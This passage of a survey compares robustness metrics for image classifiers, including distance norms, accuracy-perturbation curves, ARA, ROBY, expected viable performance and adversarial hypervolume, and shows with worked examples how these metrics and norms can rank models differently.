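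Those networks were small and the attack was strong. With a weaker attack, the overestimates can differ enough between networks to reverse their ranking. For the ImageNet networks CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, DeepFool gave average relative distances of 0.0027 and 0.0019, so CaffeNet looked more robust. The one-step fast gradient sign method gave 0.035 and 0.047, which made GoogLeNet look more robust. DeepFool's ranking is more credible because its perturbations were more than ten times smaller, though better attacks might change the ranking again.

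Comparisons before and after adversarial training are particularly risky. Bastani and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples from the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues. The adversarial frequency fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with that same method. They also used their own search, which looks for the nearest error in the region around the input where the network is linear. It found many more errors, and the frequency hardly changed, from 7.15% to 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the L-BFGS attack.

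Running the same attack again from random starting points may not help. Carlini and colleagues found that random steps before the search made little difference, although a small step towards the known nearest error let the attack find it. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it also often did badly for others. For one image of a 9, the true distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found, so taking the smallest distance over all the labels would not have corrected the overestimate.

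### Which distance to measure

Even exact distances can rank models differently in different norms. At the point (−0.4, −0.3), A's nearest error is 0.4 away in both L2 and L∞. A third classifier, with the score u + v, has its nearest error 0.49 away in L2 but 0.35 away in L∞, because an L∞ attacker can change both coordinates by the full amount. The third classifier is therefore more robust than A in L2 but less robust in L∞.

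Wang and colleagues cite work in which networks defended against L∞ attacks were easier to fool than undefended ones with L0 perturbations, which change only a few pixels. They conclude that a single norm is not enough. Scionis and colleagues say that available benchmarks do not cover these sparse perturbations. Reporting several norms separately partly solves the problem, but all of these norms treat an image as a list of unrelated numbers.

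Structural similarity, or SSIM, tries to match human vision more closely. For two images x and y, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)],

where μ is an image's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ small constants. Identical images score 1. Suppose someone brightens a CIFAR-10 image uniformly, raising its mean from 0.5 to 0.6. The change has an L2 length of 5.5, eleven times the usual budget of 0.5. But the variances and covariance stay the same, so with the constants that Guo and colleagues use, SSIM is still 0.98.

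Guo and colleagues also use a measure that gives more weight to changes in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily. They conclude that L∞ attacks are harder to see than L1 or L2 attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. For the undefended network, average SSIM was 99.9% for an L1 attack, 99.1% for L2 and 95.2% for L∞. These differences are probably due more to the budgets they chose than to the norms.

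For some changes, a physical quantity is easier to interpret than any distance between pixels. Wang and colleagues describe metrics based on the angle of a rotation or the size of a change in brightness. If we rotate the five test points around the origin and count A's mistake as 0°, the average angle needed to cause an error is 45° for A and 42° for B. B's points are all the same L2 distance from an error, but the angle needed to cause one ranges from 17° to 72°.

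An evaluator can also vary just the angle or brightness of an image in very small steps, which makes missing the nearest error much less likely. However, an angle covers only rotation, and the true label can change before the model's prediction does, as when a 6 is rotated into a 9. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* takes a more general approach and applies frequency and severity to distances measured in other spaces.

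The choice of distance measure depends on the kind of input, as Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) note in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers. For text, a common choice is edit distance, the count of character changes that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for their certificates. It is easy to calculate but corresponds poorly to meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a paraphrase might need twenty edits.

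## Hybrid metrics that combine accuracy and distance

Hybrid metrics combine a model's accuracy at many perturbation budgets into one number. They differ mainly in which budgets they include, and that choice alone often changes which model scores best.

### The accuracy-perturbation curve

An accuracy-perturbation curve plots a model's accuracy against the budget ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting error instead and called the result a robustness curve. It also defined a margin curve, which counts every change of label, whether or not the original label was right. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used accuracy-perturbation curves as a main metric to evaluate 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers.

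The curves for classifiers A and B are staircases, because each has only five test points.

| Budget | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 to just under 0.3 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 to just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 to just under 1.0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.0 and above | 0% | 0% |

A minimum-norm attack gives one distance per input, and the accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε, so an evaluator does not need a separate attack for every point on the curve. With a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues find each distance by the repeated halving described earlier, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) does the same. Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. A model that fails after 100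 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 10, even if both end at zero accuracy.

The main argument for curves is that those of different models can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, 2020) compared small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD attacks in the L∞ norm. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy.

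| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training | Large-margin and adversarial training | Large-margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255, and papers on CIFAR-10 use budgets throughout this range. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two lists of budgets with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier performs better at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Yet of 22 robustness papers they checked from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for a single budget and only five examined the whole range.

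Some crossings between robustness curves matter less than others. Dong and colleagues found that a TRADES network was more accurate than one trained with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. The larger budget is about 38/255, well above the 25/255 that has fooled people on the same kind of image, so the original label may no longer be correct at that budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet in L∞, all ten moved by at least two. But they observed only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed above the standard budget, so most of the movement in that norm seems to come from smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence on the ranking.

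A curve can also show that a network has been fitted too closely to one budget during training. On two datasets of small greyscale images, Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1, the budget used in training. A network can produce this change by moving its decision boundary just past the tested distance, which improves the reported accuracy but does little for general robustness.

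### The area under the curve is the mean distance

For n test inputs, the share with ρ(x) greater than ε is

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[ρ(xᵢ) > ε],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each input adds 1/n to the height of the curve until the budget reaches ρ(xᵢ), and nothing after that. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/n and length ρ(xᵢ), and adding up the strips gives

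∫ robust accuracy(ε) dε = (1/n) Σ ρ(xᵢ),

with the integral running over all budgets from zero upwards. The area under the whole curve is the mean minimum adversarial distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero.

The table gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.44 for A and 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 for B, which are the mean distances found earlier. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) derives the corresponding result for margin curves, where the area is the average distance to any change of label. A's misclassified point then counts as 0.1, and the area for A is 0.46.

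The identity also applies to bounds. The area under a curve of certified accuracy is the mean certified radius, again counting misclassified inputs as zero. The area under a curve from an attack is the mean distance to the adversarial examples that the attack found. The true area lies between these two values. The identity does not hold for random noise or fog, because a model may misclassify an input at one severity and classify it correctly at a higher one.

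The Defense Optimality Index (DOI), recently proposed by Scionis and colleagues, is a rescaled mean distance. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that has, for each input, the largest distance of any model in the comparison. For A and B, these largest distances are 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, which average 0.52. A's index is 0.44/0.52 = 0.85 and B's is 0.30/0.52 = 0.58. The denominator is the same for every model in the comparison, so the DOI always ranks them by mean distance.

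That ranking can differ from the one at the standard budget. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the highest L∞ index (87.7%, against 83.8% for the runner-up) had an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.5% at 8/255, lower than the 67.8% of two other models. Scionis and colleagues stress that the DOI requires no choice of ε. But the index weights all budgets equally, including budgets far larger than anyone would normally test, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

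The choice of norm also still matters, because it can change which classifier ranks higher. Göpfert and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve, but the factor differs between classifiers. A classifier with the score u + v has an area of 0.51 in L2 and 0.36 in L∞. Classifier A has an area of 0.44 in both norms, so it ranks below the other classifier in L2 and above it in L∞.

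### Accuracy-robustness area

Even random guessing is right some of the time, and one might not want to credit a model for that. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, subtract it. Their accuracy-robustness area, or ARA, is the area between the model's curve and the constant accuracy N of a naive classifier:

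ARA = ∫ (accuracy(ε) − N) dε, from ε = 0 to S,

where S is the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to N. With N = 50%, A gets 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08 and B gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A's area under the whole curve is larger, but much of it lies below the baseline.

These values use plain L2 distances. Woods and colleagues use the root mean square change, so that a change from an all-black to an all-white image always has size 1. In two dimensions, this divides the scores by √2, giving 0.06 and 0.11.

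The ARA is measured by attacking random test images until 1,000 correctly classified ones have distances. Each misclassified image found along the way adds a distance of zero, so a model with 70% clean accuracy has a list of about 1,429 distances. If the curve of accuracy against distance falls in a roughly straight line from clean accuracy A₀ to the baseline N, reaching it at distance S, the area is about ½S(A₀ − N). For a CIFAR-10 network with 90.9% clean accuracy and S of about 0.03, this formula gives 0.0121, close to the measured 0.0124.

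One of their own networks had an ARA of 0.0197, 59% higher, although its clean accuracy was only 68.4%. It became the more accurate of the two at a perturbation size of about 0.013. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is an L2 length of 0.72, which exceeds the standard budget of 0.5, so an evaluator using that budget would have preferred the network with the lower ARA. Woods and colleagues point out that a change of 0.013 is generally invisible, which is a fair reason to consider perturbations beyond the standard budget. But their network's advantage continues up to a length of about 3.9, and changes that large may well be visible.

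Their main result is an ARA of 0.0053 on ImageNet, 2.4 times the previous best of 0.0022. The older figure comes from published results for randomised smoothing, which are presumably certified accuracies. If so, the new figure is an upper bound from an attack while the older one is a proven lower bound, and the real improvement could be smaller.

McCoppin and colleagues describe the naive baseline as one divided by the number of labels, which can inflate ARA when some labels are more common than others. With two labels, this baseline is 50%. A classifier that labels everything +1 is right on 60% of the five test points at every budget, since no perturbation changes its answer. Its ARA therefore grows without limit as the range of budgets widens. The accuracy of always choosing the most common label is a safer baseline. It gives an ARA of zero for the constant classifier, 0.04 for A and 0.12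 for B.

### The ROBY ratio

*ROBY* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) presents a software tool that tests classifiers on realistic alterations of images, sounds, text or other inputs. Users can define their own alterations, and the tool's trial applications came from medicine and the car industry. According to McCoppin and colleagues, the user chooses a minimum acceptable performance θ and a range of plausible alterations. Robustness is then a/b, where b is the length of the range and a is the length of the part where performance exceeds θ.

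With θ = 50% and alterations up to 1.0, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3. If accuracy only falls as alterations grow, a is the distance at which accuracy drops below the threshold. This makes it a percentile of the distances in the test set, essentially the median when θ = 50%.

The ratio is easy to explain to someone deciding whether to use a model. For example, A works acceptably over 40% of the plausible range. But the ratio doesn't measure how far accuracy exceeds the threshold. A model with 100% accuracy up to 0.4 would score the same as A, which misclassifies a fifth of the points from the start. The score also depends on b, the largest plausible alteration. If b were 0.25, A and B would both score 1. McCoppin and colleagues rightly say that b must be the same in every comparison.

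### Expected viable performance

McCoppin and colleagues wanted a metric that, like ROBY, disregards performance too poor to be useful, but also depends on how good the remaining performance is. They adapted a definition from cognitive science, in which the robustness R of a system s is its expected functionality:

R(s) = ∫ f(s, δ) p(δ) dδ.

δ is the size of the perturbation, p(δ) is how likely that size is, and f(s, δ) is how well the system functions under it. Calculating expected viable performance (EVP) takes three steps.

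1. Functionality is the model's accuracy if that is at least the viability threshold τ, and zero otherwise. A machine that sorts post by reading handwriting might cost more than it saves once it makes errors on over 5% of letters, so its τ would be 95%.
2. Without better information, every perturbation size up to some maximum M is equally likely. M must be large enough that no model in the comparison is viable beyond it. Changing M then multiplies every score by the same factor, so the formula can leave it out.
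3. What remains is the area under the curve up to D, the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ:

EVP = ∫ accuracy(δ) dδ, from δ = 0 to D.

At τ = 50%, A is viable up to 0.4, so its EVP is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. B is viable up to 0.3, and its EVP is 0.30. The EVPs at other thresholds are as follows.

| Viability threshold | EVP of A | EVP of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
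| 75% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.30 |

A scores better than B at any threshold up to 40%, and B scores better above that. B's score is the same at every threshold because its accuracy drops from perfect to useless in a single step.

On a falling curve, EVP is the mean of ρ(x) after reducing every distance larger than D to D. For A at τ = 50%, the capped distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.28. The cap makes the mean much less sensitive to a few very large distances. Moving A's farthest point to u = −10, as in the earlier example, would not change its EVP.

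If τ equals the ARA baseline N, EVP is the ARA plus the area of a rectangle with height N and width D. For A, this gives 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.28, and for B, 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. The rectangle is larger when a model tolerates a wider range of perturbations, so A nearly equals B on EVP even though it has only about half of B's ARA.

The assumption that all perturbation sizes are equally likely can determine which model scores higher. If perturbations above 0.25 never occur and all smaller ones are equally likely, the expected functionality is 0.76 for A and 1 for B, even at τ = 30%, where A has the higher EVP. Someone who knows roughly what perturbations to expect should use that knowledge in the original integral.

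McCoppin and colleagues say that EVP also suits natural perturbations, and that precision, recall or another measure can replace accuracy. But the final formula can fail with natural perturbations, because accuracy may rise above the threshold again. In the earlier noise example, A's accuracy was 80% without noise and 82.5% at a noise level of 0.2. At τ = 82%, D and the EVP are both zero, although A is viable at a noise level of 0.2. The version in step 1 avoids this problem because it checks each perturbation size separately.

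### A default threshold from Cohen's d

For users with no cost figures to base τ on, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default that depends on the number of labels, C. It uses Cohen's d, a measure of how far a result lies from a baseline in standard deviations:

τ = 1/C + d√((1/C)(1 − 1/C)).

They use d = 0.5. With ten labels, chance accuracy is 0.1 and the standard deviation of a single guess (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so τ = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%. The default τ is 75% for 2 labels, 40% for 5, 6% for 100 and 1.7% for 1,000.

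A model that meets these thresholds does noticeably better than chance but may still be far from useful. An ImageNet model whose accuracy is at the default threshold is wrong more than 98% of the time. McCoppin and colleagues used a threshold of 50% for their own ImageNet illustrations. With many labels, the default makes EVP nearly the same as the area under the whole curve. With two labels, the default is more reasonable and would also exclude the constant classifier above.

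### The ResNet50 experiments

McCoppin and colleagues tested EVP on publicly available ResNet50 networks, mostly with CIFAR-10 images and L2-norm PGD attacks. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training with different budgets.

At τ = 70%, the network trained with a budget of 0.5 had a higher EVP than those trained with larger budgets. Training against larger perturbations improved accuracy at large distances, but mostly in the range below 70%, which does not count toward EVP. It also reduced accuracy at small distances, which lowered EVP. According to McCoppin and colleagues, this trade-off would count as an improvement under ARA.

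They then compared four networks at every threshold. The ordinary network was best when τ was above about 95%, presumably because the others did not reach that accuracy even on clean images. Between 85% and 95%, a network trained with a small budget of 0.25 was best. As the threshold fell further, networks trained with larger and larger budgets did best. A low threshold thus favours what Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) call "graceful degradation" in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a guide for US defence evaluators.

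This clearly demonstrates how EVP behaves, though only for one architecture and one attack. It also doesn't test whether a model with a higher EVP works better for its users, which would require results from a real application.

In practice, McCoppin and colleagues measure accuracy at a series of budgets ε₀ = 0, ε₁, …, ε_N and join the points with straight lines:

EVP ≈ Σ ½(f(εᵢ) + f(εᵢ₋₁))(εᵢ − εᵢ₋₁),

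where f is accuracy, or zero below the threshold. They found the result stable when the budgets were less than 0.2 apart in L2, and recommend an interval of 0.1 or less. The attack's own steps must be smaller than the interval, and theirs were 0.005 in the test of different intervals.

An interval of 0.1 may still be too coarse for a fragile model. The threshold creates a sudden drop from τ to zero, and if this drop falls between two measured budgets, it alone can cause an error of up to half the interval times τ. With an interval of 0.01, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an EVP of 6.5. This value must be in percentage points times distance, so if τ was 70% as before, the network was viable only up to a distance somewhere between 0.065 and 0.093. With an interval of 0.1, the sum would contain only the clean accuracy of roughly 95% and a zero, giving an EVP of about 4.8. For A and B, an interval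 of 0.25 gives 0.25 and 0.375 at τ = 50%, instead of 0.28 and 0.30.

### Choice, cost and the strength of the attack

A user can change which network ranks first by changing τ. In the ResNet50 comparison, each of the four networks is best at some threshold. I would not count this heavily against EVP, since applications have different requirements and accuracy at a single budget depends just as much on the choice of ε. But the threshold should come from the application, and evaluators should fix it before they see any results. Plotting EVP against τ, as McCoppin and colleagues do, shows how the results depend on the threshold.

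The hard cut-off is a bigger problem. At a threshold of 60%, A's EVP is 0.28, but at 61% it is 0.16. A larger test set would smooth out most of this jump, but a model whose clean accuracy is just below τ would still score zero, while a nearly identical model just above τ might not. McCoppin and colleagues plan to study "soft" thresholds, which would reduce the credit gradually.

The amount of computation was a serious objection when each budget needed its own attack. Covering distances up to 1 at intervals of 0.01 means attacking the whole test set 100 times. McCoppin and colleagues accept that EVP takes much more computation than a single adversarial accuracy. Minimum-norm attacks largely remove the problem because they find one distance per input. These distances give the whole curve, and their capped mean gives EVP without an interval. The attack selections of Scionis and colleagues produce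 a whole curve with 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image, roughly what AutoAttack can use at a single budget. Fog and noise have no such shortcut, so an evaluator has to test each severity.

No hybrid metric corrects the errors of a weak attack, and even small overestimates of distance can change a ranking. If an attack overestimated all of A's distances by 10% and found B's exactly, A's EVP at τ = 50% would be 0.31 and A would rank above B. A full curve does make one of the earlier warning signs easy to see, namely accuracy that stays above zero at very large budgets (unless the model gives every input the same label).

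Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save computation that has the same limitation. They reject a new model if its curve from a low-compute evaluation already lies below an established model's curve from a high-compute one, since further attacks can only lower the new model's curve. But the established model's curve is also only an upper estimate, and a stronger attack might lower it more. Their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully evaluate models with gradient masking.

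Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy belongs in a robustness metric at all. Tibo and colleagues postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is as robust as possible. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises a related practical objection that the area under the curve depends on clean accuracy, so it does not compare fairly across models that start from different levels. This is a good reason to report clean accuracy next to any hybrid score. However, someone choosing a model for use has to weigh both properties, and a hybrid score at least does so by a stated rule.

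### Areas under other curves

The same construction works for measures other than accuracy. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions and help control simulated robots. It plots the score or success rate on each task against the budget and finds the area under the curve with the trapezoid method. It then divides that area by the width of the budget range and by a scaling constant.

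*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024, not the group behind empirical boundary distance) proposes adversarial hypervolume, which is based on the model's confidence. For one input, the margin is the probability of the true label minus the highest probability of any other label, or zero if that is negative. Let F(z) be the lowest margin an attacker can achieve with a perturbation budget of z. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under F up to a maximum budget, with the budget axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged over the test set. The estimate comes from running a PGD-type attack at ten equally spaced budgets. It uses the value of F at the end of each interval, so it is slightly below the true area because F never rises.

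Hypervolume is meant to separate models with similar adversarial accuracy. Two models may both classify an image correctly at 8/255, but one may be nearly certain and the other almost undecided. However, confidence depends on the scale of the scores, which is also a problem for the Fisher metric. If A and B are logistic models and the maximum budget is 0.25, the exact hypervolumes average 0.51 for A and 0.09 for B, even though robust accuracy at that budget is 60% for A and 100% for B. Multiplying B's scores by ten raises its hypervolume to 0.66.

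The paper's own results show a similar effect. Removing the synthetic images from one network's training data reduced its adversarial accuracy in L∞ from 54.7% to 40.8%, yet its hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. Guo and colleagues suggest the network had become overconfident and conclude that evaluators need both metrics. They also present the hypervolume as a way to detect small benefits from weak defences. But all three simple defences they tested in L∞, including JPEG compression, raised adversarial accuracy by a few points and lowered the hypervolume. I would therefore use the hypervolume to study a model's confidence under attack rather than to rank models by robustness.

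### Scalar metrics as projections

Huang (2026) argues in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* that distances, robust accuracies, certificates and attack success rates each record "only one projection of a richer underlying structure". Huang describes a loss of robustness as an escape from the region where the model keeps its original decision.

Its basic object is an escape-energy field φ(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that takes the input x to the boundary of that region along an allowed path. With an ordinary norm and no restriction on paths, φ(x) is the distance to a change of label. The theory also permits other measures of size, which need not be symmetric, so adding something to an input could count as a larger change than removing it. For any budget δ, the escape set contains all inputs with φ(x) ≤ δ. The margin curve of Göpfert and colleagues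 plots the share of the data in that set against δ.

The curve shows how large the escape set is at each budget but not where it lies. At a budget of 0.25, A's robust accuracy is 60%. Both of its errors are among the three points labelled +1, so its accuracy is 33% for that label and 100% for the other. A classifier with errors spread over both labels could have the same curve, and therefore the same ARA, ROBY ratio and EVP. For a medical test, where one label means illness, how the errors are divided between the labels could matter more than any of those scores. In Huang's theory, the shape and organisation of the vulnerable regions are properties to study in their own right.

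The theory also distinguishes whether vulnerable regions exist from whether a particular attack can reach them. This extends the distinction between robust and adversarial accuracy to the path that an attack follows. Huang describes the theory's scope as structural and not algorithmic, so it does not provide a new leaderboard score. Evaluators can already apply part of it by listing which inputs fail at each budget. Every minimum-norm attack produces this information, but the usual summary leaves it out.

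## Whether the families rank models the same way

The next table lists the scores for classifiers A and B from all four families. Distances are L2, and A's misclassified point counts as zero.

| Metric | Family | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm (lower is better) | Model-based | 5 | 1 | B |
| Average Fisher norm (lower is better) | Model-based | 2.94 | 0.24 | B |
| The same, with all scores multiplied by 10 | Model-based | 3.35 | 4.52 | A |
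| Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Test-data-based | 60% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.35 | Test-data-based | 60% | 0% | A |
| Expected accuracy, noise of 0.2 | Test-data-based | 82.5% | 93.3% | B |
| Expected accuracy, noise of 1 | Test-data-based | 65% | 62% | A |
| Minimum distance | Distance-based | 0 | 0.30 | B |
| Mean distance | Distance-based | 0.44 | 0.30 | A |
| ARA | Hybrid | 0.08 | 0.15 | B |
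| ROBY ratio, threshold 50% | Hybrid | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| EVP, threshold 50% | Hybrid | 0.28 | 0.30 | B |
| EVP, threshold 30% | Hybrid | 0.36 | 0.30 | A |

Each family puts A ahead on some rows and B on others. None of these numbers depends on an attack that might have missed an error or a proof that might be loose, so two metrics can both be correct and still rank two models in opposite orders. (Loose proofs can add disagreements of their own, as interval bound propagation did for A and B.)

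B is more accurate at every budget below 0.3, and A is more accurate at every budget from 0.3 up to 1. Except in the Fisher rows, where only the scale of the scores changes, metrics that depend mostly on small perturbations therefore favour B, and those that give weight to larger perturbations favour A.

Many of the metrics must agree when two models' accuracy-perturbation curves don't cross. If one model's curve is never below the other's, its robust accuracy is at least as high at every budget, its mean, median and minimum distances are at least as large, and its ARA, ROBY ratio and EVP are at least as high. This guarantee doesn't cover adversarial severity, which can get worse when a model improves, or model-based metrics that don't depend on the curve. It also applies to only one norm at a time.

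### The norm can matter more than the family

In CIFAR-10 experiments by Guo and colleagues, adversarial accuracy and empirical boundary distance (EBD) rank the same ResNet-18 networks differently. PAT is ordinary adversarial training with PGD, ALP also encourages similar scores for an image and its attacked copy, and AWP perturbs both the images and the network's weights during training.

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy under L2 PGD | EBD | EBD-2 |
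|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| PAT | 34.5% | 52.3% | 9.3 | 46.9 |
| TRADES | 35.5% | 50.1% | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| ALP | 37.7% | 50.9% | 9.1 | 48.3 |
| AWP | 50.3% | 63.5% | 10.0 | 61.0 |

AutoAttack, presumably in the L∞ norm, ranks the defended networks AWP, ALP, TRADES, PAT. EBD ranks them AWP, PAT, ALP, TRADES, so the two metrics order four of the six pairs the same way. Including the undefended network, which ranks last on both, raises this to eight of ten. A correlation across defended and undefended models can therefore look strong even when the metrics rank the defences differently.

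This looks like a disagreement between families, but the norm explains it at least as well. EBD is a rescaled L2 distance, and its order is exactly the order of accuracy under L2 PGD. The order is also the same under L1 PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. EBD-2, which counts the steps of an iterative attack, differs from AutoAttack only in swapping PAT and TRADES. The differences among PAT, TRADES and ALP are small enough that retraining the networks might change their order, whereas AWP leads in every column. (The paper's text names TRADES as the most robust on small data sets such as this one, which its own table contradicts.)

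The results of Scionis and colleagues allow a larger comparison because they include both AutoAttack accuracy at the standard budget and the Defense Optimality Index, which always ranks models by mean distance, for 20 CIFAR-10 defences. The next table gives Spearman rank correlations calculated from those results. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

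| Rankings compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and mean distance, both in L∞ | 0.99 |
| Accuracy and mean distance, both in L2 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy in L2 and accuracy in L∞ | 0.43 |
| Mean distance in L2 and mean distance in L∞ | 0.05 |

For these models, switching from accuracy to distance changes the ranking much less than switching between the L∞ and L2 norms. One network trained against L∞ attacks ranks first by mean distance in L∞ and 16th in L2. A network trained against L1 attacks ranks third in L2 and 16th in L∞. The contrast would probably be smaller among networks that all had the same kind of training.

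Even a correlation of 0.99 does not establish which of the best models is most robust. Among the five with the largest mean distance in L∞, the correlation with accuracy is only 0.56. The accuracies of the top three are within 1.3 points of each other, and with 1,000 test images each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so their order is uncertain. In L2, removing three nearly defenceless networks lowers the correlation from 0.77 to 0.63. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the L1-trained network, which ranks third by mean distance but 14th by accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

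Even the same attack can rank models slightly differently at different perturbation budgets. *GREAT Score* (2023), which proposes an attack-free metric, compared AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 (presumably in L2, given their size) and found a Spearman correlation of 0.95. It would be unreasonable to expect a metric from another family to match AutoAttack's rankings more closely than that.

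### When success rates do not separate the models

Guo and colleagues' ImageNet results are harder to reconcile. The networks are ResNet-50s, and the "transferred attack" column gives their accuracy on L∞ perturbations made for a different network, Inception-v3.

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack | EBD | EBD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 70.6% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
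| PAT | 0.2% | 26.6% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 0.1% | 37.8% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| ALP | 0.0% | 55.7% | 45.2 | 3.0 |

The undefended network has a larger EBD than PAT, TRADES and a third defended network, SAT, with an EBD of 20.0. ALP has the largest EBD but zero accuracy under AutoAttack. EBD uses random directions, so it mostly measures tolerance of noise rather than resistance to attacks.

The transferred attack ranks the models in almost the same order as EBD, although accuracy under this attack is in the same family as AutoAttack accuracy. Its perturbations were not aimed at the network under test, which may be why its ranking is close to that of EBD, a random search. Guo and colleagues conclude that transferred attacks may be a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large data sets.

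AutoAttack accuracy isn't much use for ranking these four networks either, because they all score between 0% and 0.2%. EBD-2 separates TRADES from the others, but running AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would test more directly whether TRADES is more robust.

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had the opposite problem because their attacks nearly always succeeded. They compared 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to NASNet, on 1,000 random validation images, leaving out those a network already misclassified. For each network they measured attack success rates, the distance to adversarial examples in L2 and L∞, and CLEVER scores. They also tested how well attacks transferred between all 306 ordered pairs of networks.

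With a random target label, the one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded less than 3% of the time on every network, while the iterative attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on nearly all of them. Neither result is much help in judging which network is more robust.

Su and colleagues made the iterative attacks harder by requiring the wrong label's score to win by a fixed margin. This separated the networks, but misleadingly. At a margin of 40, the attacks' success rate on one small MobileNet was close to zero, so it looked very robust, although it was among the most vulnerable when measured by distance. Su and colleagues attribute this to differences in the range of the networks' scores.

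Classifier B has the same problem. An attacker starting at (0.2, 0.3) has to move the point 0.3 to get a score just below zero, but 2.3 to get a score of −2. Multiplying B's scores by 10 reduces the second distance to 0.5 without moving the decision boundary.

The distances and CLEVER scores gave a more consistent picture. On all three measures, robustness fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the classification error as networks became more accurate. In L∞, for example, the fitted line was

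distance = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062.

The metrics show a trend in the same direction but of different sizes. The distance predicted from accuracy is over three times as large for AlexNet (56.9% accuracy) as for NASNet (82.7%). The L2 distance is also several times as large for AlexNet, but its CLEVER score is only about twice as large.

The trend calls for some caution because Su and colleagues fitted the lines to six networks on the Pareto frontier, where no other network is better on both accuracy and robustness. Along any Pareto frontier, higher accuracy must come with lower robustness, so only the shape of the curve is informative. The small MobileNet lies well off the frontier, with an accuracy of 59.1% and low robustness on every metric. Su and colleagues also divided L2 distances by the number of pixels. The L2 length of an equal change to every pixel grows only with the square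 root of that number, so dividing by the full number makes networks with large inputs look less robust. The L∞ results don't have this problem.

For NASNet, the fitted CLEVER score is also more than twice the attack's fitted L2 distance. If both use the same scale, at least some of the CLEVER scores must be too high, as some were in the original CLEVER experiments.

### Predicting robustness from internal measures

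A white-box metric would be especially useful if it could predict accuracy under attack without running the attack. Some papers report good results for their own metrics. *RDI*, for example, compared its index with average accuracy under four attacks on five image data sets and found that the two rose together. But in the same experiments, another attack-free metric, ROBY (unrelated to the testing tool of the same name), tracked adversarial accuracy poorly, so RDI's success is not good evidence for attack-free metrics in general.

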